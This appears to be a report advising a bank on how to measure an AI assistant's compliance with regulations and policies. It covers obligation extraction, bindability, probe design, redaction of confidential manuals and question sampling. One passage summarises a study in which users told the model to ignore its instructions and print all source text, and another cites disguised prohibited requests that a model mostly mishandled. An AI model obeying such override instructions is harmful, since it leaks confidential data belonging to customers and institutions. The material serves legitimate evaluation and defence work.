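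For each requirement in a passage, a lawyer or a model then copies the exact source text and writes a plain restatement next to it. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI-assisted comments on proposed American regulations, has a useful format for this. Each entry contains the section number, the verbatim text and a summary. Thresholds, conditions and exceptions have separate entries attached to the general duty. The benchmark's instructions limit extraction to the text that will become law, which excludes the agency's explanatory remarks.

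The restatement is easier to test if it is broken into parts. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, record when a rule applies (the trigger), which part of the response it governs (the scope) and what it does (the effect). For the bank's rule "do not predict investment returns to retail customers", the record might be:

- Trigger: a retail customer asks how an investment will perform.
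- Scope: any statement about future returns.
- Effect: prohibit.

The other effects in their scheme are to permit something, first require a step such as an identity check, disclose information, withhold it, or pass the user to another channel. A bank would need to extend the list because Liu and colleagues treat mandatory risk warnings and statements that the user is talking to an AI as side notes or subtypes. These are among the obligations a financial regulator cares about most.

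Even with this structure, people and models will disagree about what a clause says. Liu and colleagues had two language models judge whether 120 extracted records were faithful to the source, and the models agreed on 80.8% of them. They agreed at least 96% of the time on the later steps of the same pipeline.

Extraction also misses obligations, and the number missed depends on the settings. *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026), a study of how the US Environmental Protection Agency responds to public comments, first searched for typical duty wording and found 569 obligations in one proposed rule. A second pass for passive constructions and duties hidden inside definitions found 278 more, an increase of 49%.

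Suppose a bank's rulebook had the same proportions, and its assistant met 90% of the obligations that were easy to find and 75% of the others. The rate would be 90% after one pass and 85% after two. The bank would report the higher rate if it stopped after the first pass, even with the same assistant and no cheating.

Looser extraction settings find more obligations but also produce more errors. In ComplianceNLP, the standard setting missed about 2.1 obligations per 100-page document and raised 1.3 false alerts a day, while a looser setting missed 0.7 and raised 3.7. For measuring a compliance rate, looser settings followed by a human check are probably better, because a reviewer reading the extracted list can delete false obligations but won't see the ones the system missed.

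### Lost qualifiers

The most awkward extraction errors are restatements that are nearly right. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) describes a method for turning policies into machine-readable rules. Its list of recurrent failures includes softened or dropped qualifiers, nested exceptions, and blurred distinctions between "may", "should" and "shall".

Rhodes and Singer measured how often this happens in BMMS. An expert compared 56 extracted rules with their source text and judged 53 (94.6%) faithful. But the expert's notes show that several of those 53 had lost a qualifying clause. One prohibition had lost its exemption for cases where obeying it would enable a more severe harm. Another rule, on how the model should handle instructions from other AI agents, had lost the provision that the model need not follow them.

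If extraction drops an exemption, a probe written from the extracted rule tests a stricter rule than the real one, so a system that correctly uses the exemption may be marked as breaking the rule. This inflates measured violations, although Rhodes and Singer's judge also sees the source excerpt and may catch some of these cases. Extraction errors can also hide violations, so their conclusion that measured violations are "inflated, never suppressed" is too strong. For example, if extraction drops "before any fee waivers" from FINRA's rule on expense ratios, an answer that gives only the lower, subsidised ratio will pass when it should fail.

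The remedy is for a second reader to compare each restatement with its source and look only for missing conditions and exceptions, because readers asked only whether the rule is "faithful" evidently miss them.

### Which obligations an answer can breach

Most obligations in a financial rulebook, such as a duty to keep chat records, do not apply to any particular answer. BMMS therefore keeps only bindable obligations, those an AI system could meet or breach in a single answer or tool call (an action such as sending an email or looking up an account).

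Rhodes and Singer extracted 1,003 candidate obligations from 11 documents. Three models from different companies then filled in a questionnaire about each one. At least two of the three models classified 489 obligations (48.8%) as bindable, and all three classified 309 that way. From the 489, Rhodes and Singer removed 88 because testing them would have meant asking models for content that the providers' usage policies prohibit. Another four never entered the probe set, which left 397.

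The proportion of bindable obligations varied enormously between types of document:

| Type of document | Candidates | Judged bindable | In the final probe set | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers' specifications | 572 | 68.0% | 295 | 0.708 |
| AI-transparency laws | 62 | 32.3% | 19 | 0.461 |
| Conduct regulation | 181 | 25.4% | 46 | 0.494 |
| Analytical guidance | 163 | 16.0% | 26 | 0.587 |
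| Acceptable-use policy | 25 | not reported | 11 | 0.473 |

The main reason is that regulation binds firms, even when it concerns what a chatbot says. For instance, Article 50 of the AI Act makes disclosure a design duty on the provider. Rhodes and Singer had predicted that 60% to 90% of the article's obligations would be bindable, but the panel accepted 39.3%.

Sorting passages by verb would not have worked. *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026), on deriving software requirements from legal texts, points out that a duty may bind an organisation without implying a software requirement, while a clause with no duty wording may imply one. The expert who checked BMMS likewise found that five of ten passages that merely described behaviour still bound the AI system.

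That expert also judged 60 obligations without knowing which ones the panel had kept, and agreed with 23 of the 30 it had kept. Agreement was 94.4% for developers' specifications (17 of 18), 66.7% for conduct regulation (4 of 6) and 50.0% for analytical guidance (2 of 4). The expert rejected the other two, which came from the transparency laws and the acceptable-use policy.

This is one person's opinion of very few items, and the 95% interval for conduct regulation runs from 30% to 90%. Still, it is a warning for a bank, because if the two-thirds figure is about right, about 15 of the 46 conduct rules in the probe set don't really bind the assistant, and a model loses marks for "breaking" them.

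The panel made the opposite mistake with developers' specifications. The expert would have kept 10 of the 18 specification items that the panel rejected, but none of the eight rejected from conduct regulation and analytical guidance. Specifications often describe how the assistant behaves, and the panel tended not to recognise these descriptions as binding. Correcting for both kinds of error raises the bindable share of the specifications to 82.0%, lowers that of analytical guidance to 8.0%, and gives about 17% for conduct regulation. So the gap between types of document is real, and if anything the table understates it.

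Rhodes and Singer conclude that vendors, rather than regulators, write the documents that govern AI behaviour. That is a fair description of where to find rules that are easy to test. But a vendor's specification has no authority over a bank's dealings with its customers, so the bank can't replace its own 181 obligations with the vendor's 572, even though the vendor's are easier to test.

The bank can also state the coverage next to the rate, for example "46 of 181 extracted obligations tested", and show by other means that it meets the rest. Another option is to write its own rules for how the assistant carries out the bank's duties, such as "if a customer asks whether you are human, say that you are an AI". Those rules are bindable. The bank would then be claiming compliance with its own policy for meeting Article 50, so a lawyer should check that the policy meets the article.

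### Writing and freezing the probes

Some bindable obligations can't be checked from a conversation alone. Varshney and colleagues give the example of a rule that lets an assistant offer medical advice if a physician has authorised it. A judge who sees only the chat can't tell whether a physician has. Varshney and colleagues dropped such rules and kept only prohibitions, which left 1,100 rules. Their test can show clearly whether models avoid forbidden content, but it can't detect a missing disclosure. A bank with access to its own logs could keep more of the dropped rules.

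Each remaining obligation then needs probes, and each probe must be checked to confirm that it tests the intended rule. Compass uses a separate model to list every policy that a question touches, and keeps the question only if the list includes its intended policy. Human reviewers of the harder questions agreed with this check about 90% of the time.

The team then freezes the set of probes and computes a hash, which is a short string calculated from a file's contents. If anyone changes even one character, the hash will almost certainly change, so an auditor can confirm that two tests used identical questions. To show that the file existed before testing started, the team has to deposit the hash with somebody else beforehand.

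### The same model under different rulebooks

GPT-4o scores about 25 points lower on transparency laws than on developers' specifications. The transparency-law score is based on only 19 rules, with a 95% interval of 0.34 to 0.58. That interval is still below the one for the specifications, 0.66 to 0.75, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

A bank has to run the test on its own corpus. It can't estimate the score for its own rulebook by subtracting 25 points from a published score on a specification, because other models don't show the same gap between specifications and regulation. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest on analytical guidance, at 0.917 and 0.928, and their differences between types of document were within the margin of error.

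Two documents of the same type can also differ in difficulty. Every model that Rhodes and Singer tested on both specifications scored higher on Anthropic's than on OpenAI's. The difference was 12.3 points for both OpenAI's own GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. A vendor could therefore gain about 12 points by choosing the easier specification, and still truthfully report compliance with "a leading AI developer's published standard".

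The best protection is to fix the documents and the extraction settings before looking at any output. Rhodes and Singer choose their settings by type of document. A setting that keeps only statements with "must" or "shall" suits a statute, but it would delete nearly everything in developers' specifications, which mostly say "should". Rhodes and Singer write that choosing a setting because it yields a pleasing number of rules biases the corpus.

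They also wrote down what share of the obligations in each of three laws they expected to be bindable, and published the results whether or not the predictions held. Two held and the one for Article 50 failed. They admit that outsiders have no proof the predictions came first, so a bank has good reason to file its own choices with its auditor.

Some choices matter less. When Rhodes and Singer recalculated the scores on two developers' specifications using a stricter definition of bindable, the scores changed by −2.5 to +5.1 points and the models' ranking stayed the same.

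### Rules that conflict

Any sizable corpus will contain rules that can conflict. The carmaker in Compass lets its chatbot describe the defects behind a safety recall but forbids it to discuss quality complaints. A driver who asks what is wrong with the brakes on a recalled car could easily trigger both rules.

Compass deals with this by discarding any permitted question that also touches a prohibited topic, while keeping prohibited questions even if they touch permitted topics. This gives every remaining question a clear label, but removes some of the questions where a real chatbot would most need guidance. Liu and colleagues keep such questions and write down in advance what a correct answer must provide and avoid.

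Another possible default is that the stricter rule wins. Garigliotti and colleagues similarly told the model to follow the stricter verb when the question and the manual disagree. This resolves a conflict between "shall" and "should", but it doesn't help when one rule requires the bank to disclose a fee and another requires it to keep the terms of the same contract confidential, because the assistant breaks a rule either way.

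The bank therefore needs an order of precedence that puts law above internal policy and a specific exception above a general rule, and a named person to decide any conflicts the order doesn't resolve. It should settle conflicts between rules before the test. Otherwise the judge will settle them one answer at a time, probably inconsistently.

### Versions and effective dates

Rulebook changes don't take effect everywhere at once. At Equinor, an oil platform may stay on an older procedure because the new one needs a valve that doesn't fit its equipment. "The current manual" can therefore mean different documents on different platforms, and the same answer can be right on one platform and wrong on another.

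The version of the model also matters. The OpenAI specification in BMMS dates from December 2025, sixteen months after the version of GPT-4o that Rhodes and Singer tested against it, so GPT-4o could be expected to break rules that OpenAI had not yet published in that form. To check whether this explained the failures, Rhodes and Singer also tested GPT-5.5, which came out four months after the specification. It broke 31.7% of the hard constraints on the same probes, compared with 41.5% for GPT-4o, so the model's age explains some of the failures but far from all.

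Each legal obligation needs a start date and, where relevant, an end date, because a duty can start to apply well after the law is published. The judge should apply the rules in force on the day of the answer. A test in December 2026 that includes the AI Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems counts breaches of duties that nobody yet has. Applying current rules to old chat logs causes a similar error. Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026, so a chat that July with no sign that the customer was talking to an AI did not breach it, though the same chat in September might have.

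A live assistant's documents can also be newer than the rulebook used to test it. RegGuard's document store picks up new, changed and deleted files automatically, while Yang and colleagues ran their evaluation on a single snapshot of the drive, which is the right way to keep an experiment consistent. But if a bank's assistant reads the new manual while the judge still marks against the old one, the assistant will lose marks for answers that correctly follow the new manual.

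Changes to the rulebook also make trends hard to interpret. Suppose the assistant met 90 of 100 obligations last year, and the bank has since replaced 20 of them. This year it meets the same 72 of the 80 unchanged obligations and 14 of the 20 new ones. The rate falls from 90% to 86%, although the assistant does no worse on the obligations tested in both years. The bank can show this by publishing the rate on the unchanged obligations, which stays at 90%, next to the full rate.

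### What another team needs to rebuild the corpus

Rhodes and Singer released enough material for others to reconstruct their corpus from the original documents. Combining their list with the practices of the other teams gives a reasonable minimum:

- For each document: its title, version, source, retrieval date, dates in force and hash, with a note of any file or page that the software could not read.
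- For each obligation: the exact source text and its location, the restatement, the conditions and exceptions, its precedence over other rules, each vote on whether it is bindable, and the reason for any exclusion.
- For the extraction: the prompts, the settings, the date on which the team chose them, and the exact version of every model.
- For the probes: the full text, the obligation that each one tests, and the hash of the frozen set.

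The note about unreadable files is easy to skip, but it can matter a great deal. At Roche, the software failed to extract text from 140 of 454 PDF files on the first attempt, mostly because they were scans or images. Character recognition, which reads text from pictures, reduced the failures to five. Without it, almost a third of the PDFs would have been missing from the corpus, and a reader couldn't have detected this from the finished list of obligations alone.

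The team should also save each model's raw output, because rerunning the extraction may not reproduce it. Even a careful record may not identify the exact model version, because some providers, Google for instance, don't publish dated identifiers for their models.

Records for each obligation also let outsiders resolve small inconsistencies. The published rate of 68.0% implies that 389 of the 572 obligations from developers' specifications were bindable. But the final probe set contains 295 of them, and Rhodes and Singer account for 91 removals, which makes 386, or 67.5%. The three missing obligations don't affect any conclusion, and another team can use the individual votes to trace them.

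## Redacting institutional documents without spoiling the test

A bank can rarely share its full policy corpus with another team, because internal manuals contain names, limits and contract terms that outsiders shouldn't see. It therefore redacts the manuals first, which changes the test, because an assistant can't apply a spending limit that the bank has blacked out. The same answers can produce a compliance rate of 81% or 96%, depending on how the bank scores the questions about that limit.

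### What the bank has to hide

Suppose the bank's conduct manual contains this invented rule:

> From 1 March 2026, the Head of Treasury must approve any gift worth more than $250 from Tarn Valley Shipping before an employee accepts it.

The bank would hesitate to publish this rule, even though it contains no individual customer's name or account number. Only one person is Head of Treasury, so the role identifies that person. Tarn Valley is a client and may have asked the bank to keep the relationship private. Anyone who wants to influence an employee could learn from the $250 limit how much they can spend before a second person hears about it. Pricing formulas and fraud-detection thresholds are similar secrets, but more valuable. The date could also help a reader guess the client if newspapers reported a large loan to a shipping company in late February 2026.

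Chat logs also contain account data and whatever customers type about their health, debts or relatives. The bank's identity is probably the hardest thing to hide, because product names, branch addresses, file properties and any sentence that also appears in its public code of conduct all reveal it.

### What the standards protect

Guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services explains the two ways to de-identify patient information under the HIPAA Privacy Rule. Under Expert Determination, a person with suitable statistical knowledge concludes that there is only a very small risk of the expected recipient identifying a patient, and documents the analysis. Under Safe Harbor, the organisation removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, account numbers, most places smaller than a state, and all parts of dates except the year. It must also have no actual knowledge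 that the remaining information could identify someone.

A hospital that applied Safe Harbor to the gift rule would remove almost nothing. Amounts and job titles are not on Safe Harbor's list of identifiers. The start date doesn't relate to a patient, and the client's name would have to be removed only if the client employed a patient. Staff names can also stay, because Safe Harbor doesn't explicitly require an organisation to remove the names of its own workforce.

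Safe Harbor is more useful for chat logs, because it applies to free text as well as to database fields. It still leaves a lot to judgement. In examples from HHS, a hospital must delete a note that a patient is executive vice president of the state university, but may keep a stand-alone "Newark, NJ" if nobody can tell what it refers to. HHS also says that after either method of de-identification, the risk of identification is very small but "not zero".

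The GDPR covers personal data but not anonymous data. Pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and somebody keeps the key, are harder to classify. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with them in September 2025 in EDPS v SRB. The facts are in its press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, without having told the commenters that Deloitte would receive them.

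The court held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone who holds them, because a recipient may have no way to identify anyone. But the Board still had to tell people about the transfer, because that duty depends on whether the collector could identify them at the time of collection, regardless of what the recipient can see later. By the same reasoning, a bank that plans to give customers' chats to an outside tester should tell customers when it collects the chats, even if the tester will see codes instead of names.

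The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance on the GDPR, built on this judgment in a draft of July 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the public could comment until 30 October. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), data are anonymous for a particular holder if the likelihood of that holder identifying anyone is insignificant, given the means it is reasonably likely to use. The guidelines set three criteria:

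- No Record Isolation: the data contain no unique combination of attributes that belongs to one person.
- No Linkage: nobody can match a record to information about the same person elsewhere.
- No Inference: nobody can use the data to work out something specific and meaningful about one person.

Data that meet all three are safely anonymous, while data that fail one need further analysis.

Under the draft, redacted chats remain personal data in the hands of a testing firm that works on the bank's instructions, because the bank holds the key and what matters is what the bank can identify. The chats may be anonymous for an independent auditor who decides what to examine and how. The draft also doesn't treat a contractual promise not to re-identify anyone as a legal prohibition, so a confidentiality agreement can only supplement technical measures. Under the draft, the bank also shouldn't describe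 a file as "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people in it are still identifiable. The Head of Treasury probably is, since anyone may be able to look up that person's name.

The GDPR and HIPAA protect people, so they do little to protect Tarn Valley Shipping. Two technical standards are broader. *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (ISO/IEC 27559, 2022), a de-identification framework, uses the term "data principal" for whoever the data are about, including organisations. It also distinguishes between releasing data outright and letting an outsider work with them under the owner's oversight, for example through a virtual access portal. NIST's guide *De-Identifying Government Datasets* covers disclosure risks to "individuals and establishments".

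Neither standard is mainly about policy manuals. According to its ISO/IEC scope statement, the framework is for organisations that handle personally identifiable information, and the NIST guide is meant to keep government data useful for statistics. An average is still usable after a few details are removed from the records behind it, but a rule can't be applied without its threshold. A bank can borrow the procedures for assessing risk, but it has to write its own list of what to hide in the manual and from whom.

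### Four treatments of one rule

The bank could redact the gift rule in at least four ways:

| Treatment | What the tester sees |
|---|---|
| Black-out | From ████, the ████ must approve any gift worth more than ████ from ████ before an employee accepts it. |
| Typed placeholder | From DATE-1, the ROLE-1 must approve any gift worth more than AMOUNT-1 from COMPANY-1 before an employee accepts it. |
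| Consistent substitute | From 15 March 2026, the Head of Property must approve any gift worth more than $300 from Corley Freight before an employee accepts it. |
| Generalisation | From early 2026, a senior manager must approve any gift above a limit of between $100 and $500 from a transport company before an employee accepts it. |

Placeholders and substitutes are the same throughout the manual, so every mention of Tarn Valley becomes COMPANY-1 or Corley Freight. In the substituted version, the bank has also moved all dates forward by 14 days and multiplied all amounts by 1.2. The treatment determines which questions the tester can still use:

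| Question | Black-out | Placeholder | Substitute | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can an employee accept the gift first and get approval afterwards? | Answerable | Answerable | Answerable | Answerable |
| Does a $400 gift from Tarn Valley need approval? | Lost | Lost | Answerable after conversion | Lost |
| Who must approve it? | Lost | Only as "ROLE-1" | Answerable after conversion | Only as "a senior manager" |
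| Does the same person approve hospitality, under another rule? | Lost | Answerable | Answerable | Lost |
| Did the rule apply on 10 February 2026? | Lost | Lost | Answerable after conversion | Lost |

Generalisation works better than the table suggests when the amounts are far from the limit, as with a $600 gift that clearly needs approval or a $50 gift that clearly doesn't. But many of the interesting questions concern amounts near the limit, and generalisation removes those questions.

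Substitutes keep all five questions usable, but they are the easiest to get wrong. The bank must convert the question and the reference answer along with the manual. Under the original rule, a $280 gift needs approval. If the bank raises the limit to $300 and forgets to convert the question, the gift no longer needs approval, and the judge will mark a correct answer as wrong. Converted dates can also cross legal boundaries. A chatbot rule that starts on 25 July 2026 would move to 8 August, after the AI Act's disclosure duty began to apply. The bank should not change figures from public law, because they aren't secret and the model may remember the real ones from training.

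The judge needs the converted text too. *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for judges of customer-service conversations, describes a model judge that wrongly reported a violation. The guideline promised an upload link through the customer's chosen channel. The assistant called that channel "this call channel", which was the same thing in that conversation. A judge working from the original manual could easily make the same mistake about Corley Freight.

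A reasonable compromise is to use numbered placeholders for people and companies, and consistent substitutes for amounts and dates. The placeholders shouldn't contain hints such as initials. HIPAA similarly requires that the codes a hospital uses to re-identify its own records not be derived from information about the patient.

Hashes can also reveal hidden values. If the bank publishes a hash of the original gift rule next to a copy with only the amount blacked out, anyone can try $1, $2, $3 and so on until the hash matches. The bank can prevent this by adding a long random string to the text before hashing it, and giving that string only to the auditor.

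### What happens to the rate

Suppose the bank has 200 questions, 30 of which depend on values that it will redact. With the original manual, 180 answers comply, including 18 of those 30. The bank then blacks out the values and runs the test again. The assistant answers "cannot tell" to all 30, and 162 of its other 170 answers comply, as before.

| Test and treatment of the 30 questions | Calculation | Rate |
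|---|---|---|
| Original manual | 180 ÷ 200 | 90% |
| Redacted manual, 30 dropped | 162 ÷ 170 | 95.3% |
| Redacted manual, "cannot tell" counts as failure | 162 ÷ 200 | 81% |
| Redacted manual, "cannot tell" counts as compliant | (162 + 30) ÷ 200 | 96% |

None of the three redacted rates is close to 90%. Dropping the 30 questions raises the rate because they were harder than the rest. On the original manual, compliance was 60% for those questions and 95.3% for the others. This is likely to happen in practice too, since a vague answer is less likely to be correct when a question asks for an exact limit, date or approver.

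Counting "cannot tell" as a failure penalises the assistant for the bank's redaction. Counting it as compliant is fairer, because "cannot tell" is the right answer when the limit is missing, and much better than inventing one. But then the 96% partly measures whether the assistant admits that information is missing, and gives no evidence of whether it would apply the $250 limit correctly if it could see it. Deciding how to count refusals raises a similar problem, except that here the tester removed the information.

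If redaction leaves the other 170 answers unchanged, an outsider who has only the redacted results can still work out that the compliance rate on the original manual is between 81% and 96%, depending on how many of the 30 answers that depend on hidden values would have complied. The range is 15 percentage points wide because those 30 answers are 15% of the 200. To narrow it to two points, the bank would have to choose a redaction method that affects no more than four questions.

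The bank could also avoid the problem by writing its questions from the redacted manual, so that none of them needs a hidden value. That has the same effect as dropping the 30, but is harder to notice, because the report would show 200 questions and no exclusions. Redacting first is still the right order, as long as the bank then labels the questions that depend on hidden values instead of avoiding them.

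### Running the test on both versions

The best solution is for the bank to run the same questions on both versions of the manual, inside its own systems, and publish both rates and the difference. Everything else should stay the same, including the model version, the settings and the judge. If the assistant normally sends passages to an outside company's model, the test will also send the original text there, so the bank should use only a provider it already trusts with the manual.

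Suppose the bank has used consistent substitutes this time, and 180 answers comply on the original manual and 176 on the redacted one. It can report rates of 90% and 88%, but it should also report how many individual verdicts changed. The drop of four could mean that four answers became noncompliant, or that seven became noncompliant and three became compliant. In the second case, redaction changed ten verdicts, so it disturbed the test more than the two-point difference in rates suggests.

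Some verdicts would change even without redaction, because language models don't always give the same answer twice. The bank can measure how many by running the original version a second time. If nine verdicts change between the two original runs and ten change between the original and the redacted version, redaction probably had little effect.

With both rates published, an outside team can run the redacted test itself. If it gets about 88%, it has confirmed the rate for the redacted documents. Readers still have to trust the bank about the 90% rate for the originals, unless an auditor gets access to them.

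A paired run also tests the assumption that the other 170 answers stay the same, which may well be wrong. An assistant built on retrieval-augmented generation finds passages partly by their words. If the bank removes "Tarn Valley" from the gift rule but a customer's question still contains the name, the assistant may not find the rule at all. It would then get even the first question in the table wrong, although the redacted text still contains the answer.

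### What automatic redaction misses and what it destroys

Redaction can fail by leaving a confidential item visible or by removing information that the test needs. The bank should measure these separately:

- Miss rate = (confidential items still visible) ÷ (confidential items in the original)
- Usefulness lost = (questions answerable before redaction but not after) ÷ (questions answerable before)

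A single accuracy score would combine two very different harms: missed redactions and lost questions. If a manual contains 400 confidential items and the redaction software misses eight, the miss rate is only 2%. But if one of the eight is a footnote that mentions Tarn Valley where the main text has COMPANY-1, a reader can connect everything in the manual about COMPANY-1 to Tarn Valley. The EDPB similarly counts a re-identification technique as successful even if it works on only one person in a large dataset. Each lost question is less serious, so an average is a fair way to measure them.

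Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *SD-RAG*, measured both kinds of failure in a system that hides information while it answers questions. They had a language model write 20 short articles containing sensitive details, such as a patient's name or a dose of medicine, and checked them by hand. The test set also included 120 plain-language rules about what to hide. Each test question touched on something sensitive that a good answer didn't need to reveal.

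Al Masoud and colleagues compared three designs. In the first, the answering model received the full text with an instruction to follow the hiding rules. In the other two, a separate step redacted the text before the answering model received it, either by rephrasing the sensitive parts or by replacing them with placeholders. The privacy score is the share of relevant hiding rules that an answer follows. The completeness score measures how closely the answer matches the safe facts in a reference answer. They repeated the test with an attack in which the user told the model, as part of the question, to ignore its instructions and print everything it had received.

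| Design | Privacy | Completeness | Privacy under attack | Completeness under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding rules in the instructions | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Rephrasing first | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Placeholders first | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

A bank shouldn't give testers an assistant that holds the unredacted manual and rely on it to withhold confidential content. With that design, answers broke half the relevant rules on what to hide even when users asked honest questions, and 80% under attack. The abstract reports an improvement of "up to 58%" in the privacy score, meaning a rise of 58 percentage points, from 0.20 to 0.78, which almost quadrupled the score.

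Placeholders protected privacy best, but answers still broke about one in six of the relevant rules. Both answering models were small models from 2024, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and current models would probably do better. Even so, a bank that redacts its manual automatically should have a person check the redacted version before sharing it outside the bank.

The loss of completeness is relevant to the bank's 170 questions because the questions in this experiment, like the bank's, could be answered without the hidden details. Redaction still lowered the completeness score from 0.69 to between 0.60 and 0.62, presumably because it also removed some harmless text. It's hard to say how many facts were lost, because the score adds up degrees of similarity between sentences. A model under attack that printed its source text instead of answering the question still scored 0.58. A score of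 0.60 therefore doesn't mean that 60% of the facts were present, and the loss in usefulness could be larger than the drop in score.

The privacy score can err in the other direction. It depends on whether specific words, such as "Dr. Smith", appear in the answer, so an answer that clearly identifies the doctor without using the name gets full marks. This probably inflates the scores for rephrasing more than those for placeholders, because rephrasing aims to keep the text's general meaning.

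Al Masoud and colleagues also tested summaries, which work somewhat like generalisation. When the system could search only summaries of the articles, its privacy score was 0.81, compared with 0.74 when it searched the original passages, but completeness fell from 0.64 to 0.53. The system was already rephrasing the text in both cases, so these differences come from the summaries. Summaries are a poor choice for testing compliance with exact rules, because they reduced completeness more than they improved privacy.

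### Recovering what the bank has hidden

Readers may still be able to work out what was removed, even if every item on the list is gone. Al Masoud and colleagues give the example of an imaginary police database whose policy is to hide the names of people who committed minor offences. A user who knows that the database contains only one John Doe asks what offence he committed. The system replies that "a man" did not pay for parking. The reply leaves out the name, as required, but the user can be fairly confident that the man is John Doe. Their experiments assumed that attackers have no background knowledge, so they don't measure how often such inferences would succeed.

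Readers can recover hidden numbers by subtraction. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 in total. An internal report says that there are six engineers, and that the five in one team earn €480,000 between them. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. Similarly, if a bank blacks out one fee in a table but leaves the total, readers can calculate the missing fee.

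People used to need time and patience to make these deductions. The EDPB expects AI, especially agents that carry out many steps by themselves, to reduce the time and cost of finding and combining the extra information. A bank that decided three years ago that nobody would bother to identify its clients should therefore reconsider. The EDPB also warns against relying on an outsider's lack of motivation, which is hard to prove and can change.

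The bank can test this before it releases anything. The ISO/IEC framework lists adversarial testing as one way to assess identifiability. The bank could give a redacted policy manual to someone who has never seen the original, let them use an AI agent that can search the web, and ask them to name the bank, its clients and the people in each role. The agent should run on a system the bank already trusts, since a correct guess on an outside service would itself be a leak.

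Correct guesses alone are a poor measure, because a long enough list will include some right answers. In another example, the EDPB doesn't count it as identification when someone infers the salaries of all the employees in a large organisation but gets only one right and can't tell which. The tester should record how confident they are in each name before seeing the answers. If they get a name right with good reason, the document needs more redaction. The bank should then repeat the paired run, because the extra redaction may have made more questions unanswerable.

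### Two teams that used real company material

Yang and colleagues based CompliBench on real guidelines from companies that run customer-service centres. They anonymised the guidelines, merged those that overlapped and used a language model to write more. For each of three industries (airlines, healthcare and insurance), the model produced ten customer requests, such as booking a flight, and three alternative procedures for each request. Yang and colleagues also had overly similar procedures rewritten.

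The expansion probably protects the original companies better than anonymisation alone, since a reader can't easily tell which rules are real. But the final rulebook is no longer any real company's. That is fine for CompliBench, which tests whether judges can spot violations of whatever rules they receive, but a bank's compliance rate measured against expanded rules would have the same limits as one measured against invented policies. In describing this step, CompliBench also doesn't explain how the anonymisation was done, so another team couldn't repeat it.

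The other team, Liu and colleagues, studied requests that involve several policies at once, using 1,000 real exchanges from the chatbots of an organisation they call Company M. Before any annotator saw the exchanges, Company M removed direct identifiers, account and order numbers, phone numbers, addresses and personal details from both the user's question and the chatbot's reply. If sensitive content remained, it redacted the exchange further or excluded it. The annotators had instructions not to guess anyone's identity, and they labelled only the type of policy involved and whether the reply was wrong.

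Redacting before annotation is the right order for a bank too, because each additional reader of the raw logs could leak them. But excluding exchanges can change the measured error rate. The chats with the most personal detail are probably the ones in which customers discuss complicated problems with their own accounts. In Company M's data, 29.0% of replies were wrong when several policies applied, compared with 17.4% overall. If the company had excluded another 100 exchanges of that kind, adding them back would have raised the overall error rate to 18.5%. That is a small effect for a large number of exclusions, but readers can do this calculation only if the bank publishes how many exchanges it excluded.

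Liu and colleagues also protect organisations' identities, which most standards neglect. Before releasing a case, they check whether the industry, region, interface description, time and content together leave fewer than a minimum number of plausible organisations. If so, they make the details less specific, remove the transcript or report the case only as part of a total. For example, "a bank in Omaha with a brokerage arm" might become "an American bank".

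Their protocol doesn't specify the minimum number. A bank that adopts the method should choose one before it looks at the cases, and count organisations as an outsider would, using everything the bank publishes about the test, including the names on the report. Three of this study's seven authors work at Meituan, a Chinese company. That doesn't establish who Company M is, but it makes Meituan an obvious first guess.

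## Sampling the questions and stating the uncertainty

Once the bank has redacted its manual, it can choose its questions. The choice matters because the same model can score 45% on one mix and 98% on another.

The bank might want the compliance rate in real traffic or the rate on a test filled with hard questions to find failures. The rate in real traffic is the share of customers' questions that get a compliant answer, and a supervisor needs it to estimate how many breaches happen in a day. Engineers need the rate on the test, because a question that exposes a serious fault may come up in ordinary traffic only once a month.

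### One model, two rates

Choi and colleagues tested GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, on the four kinds of question in Compass. The scores are Policy Alignment Scores, which count a response as correct if the chatbot answered or refused as the policy required. The last column is a hypothetical mix of customers' questions.

| Kind of question | Number in Compass | GPT-5's score | Share of hypothetical traffic |
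|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, permitted | 384 | 99.78% | 98% |
| Hard, permitted | 2,177 | 96.62% | 0% |
| Plain, prohibited | 516 | 13.01% | 2% |
| Disguised, prohibited | 2,843 | 3.27% | 0% |

Pooling all 5,920 questions gives a rate of about 45%, but the numbers in the second column only reflect how Choi and colleagues built the set. Compass contains up to six disguised questions for each plain prohibited one, so disguised questions make up 48% of the set, a far larger share than a bank would get from its customers.

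To estimate the rate in traffic, the bank weights each score by how often customers ask that kind of question:

- Traffic rate = sum of (share of traffic × rate for that kind of question)

With the hypothetical mix, this is 0.98 × 99.78% + 0.02 × 13.01%, or 98.0%.

That 98% is correct for this traffic, but a compliance officer most needs to know that GPT-5 would mishandle most prohibited requests. Out of 10,000 questions a day, 200 would be prohibited requests, and GPT-5 would mishandle about 174 of them, compared with about 22 of the other 9,800. The overall rate also depends heavily on the guessed share of prohibited requests. If that share were 5%, the rate would be 95.4%.

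The four scores are averages over eight invented organisations, weighted equally although one has 1,015 questions and another has 471. Weighting by the number of questions raises the score on disguised requests from 3.27% to about 3.6% but leaves the pooled rate at 45%. Differences between organisations matter more than the weighting. On plain prohibited requests, GPT-5 scored 28.6% for the carmaker, 16.9% for the bank and 1.3% for the recruitment firm. Choi and colleagues ran GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting, which they considered realistic for a deployed chatbot. It might have done better with more reasoning, and these scores are not reliable evidence of how current models perform.

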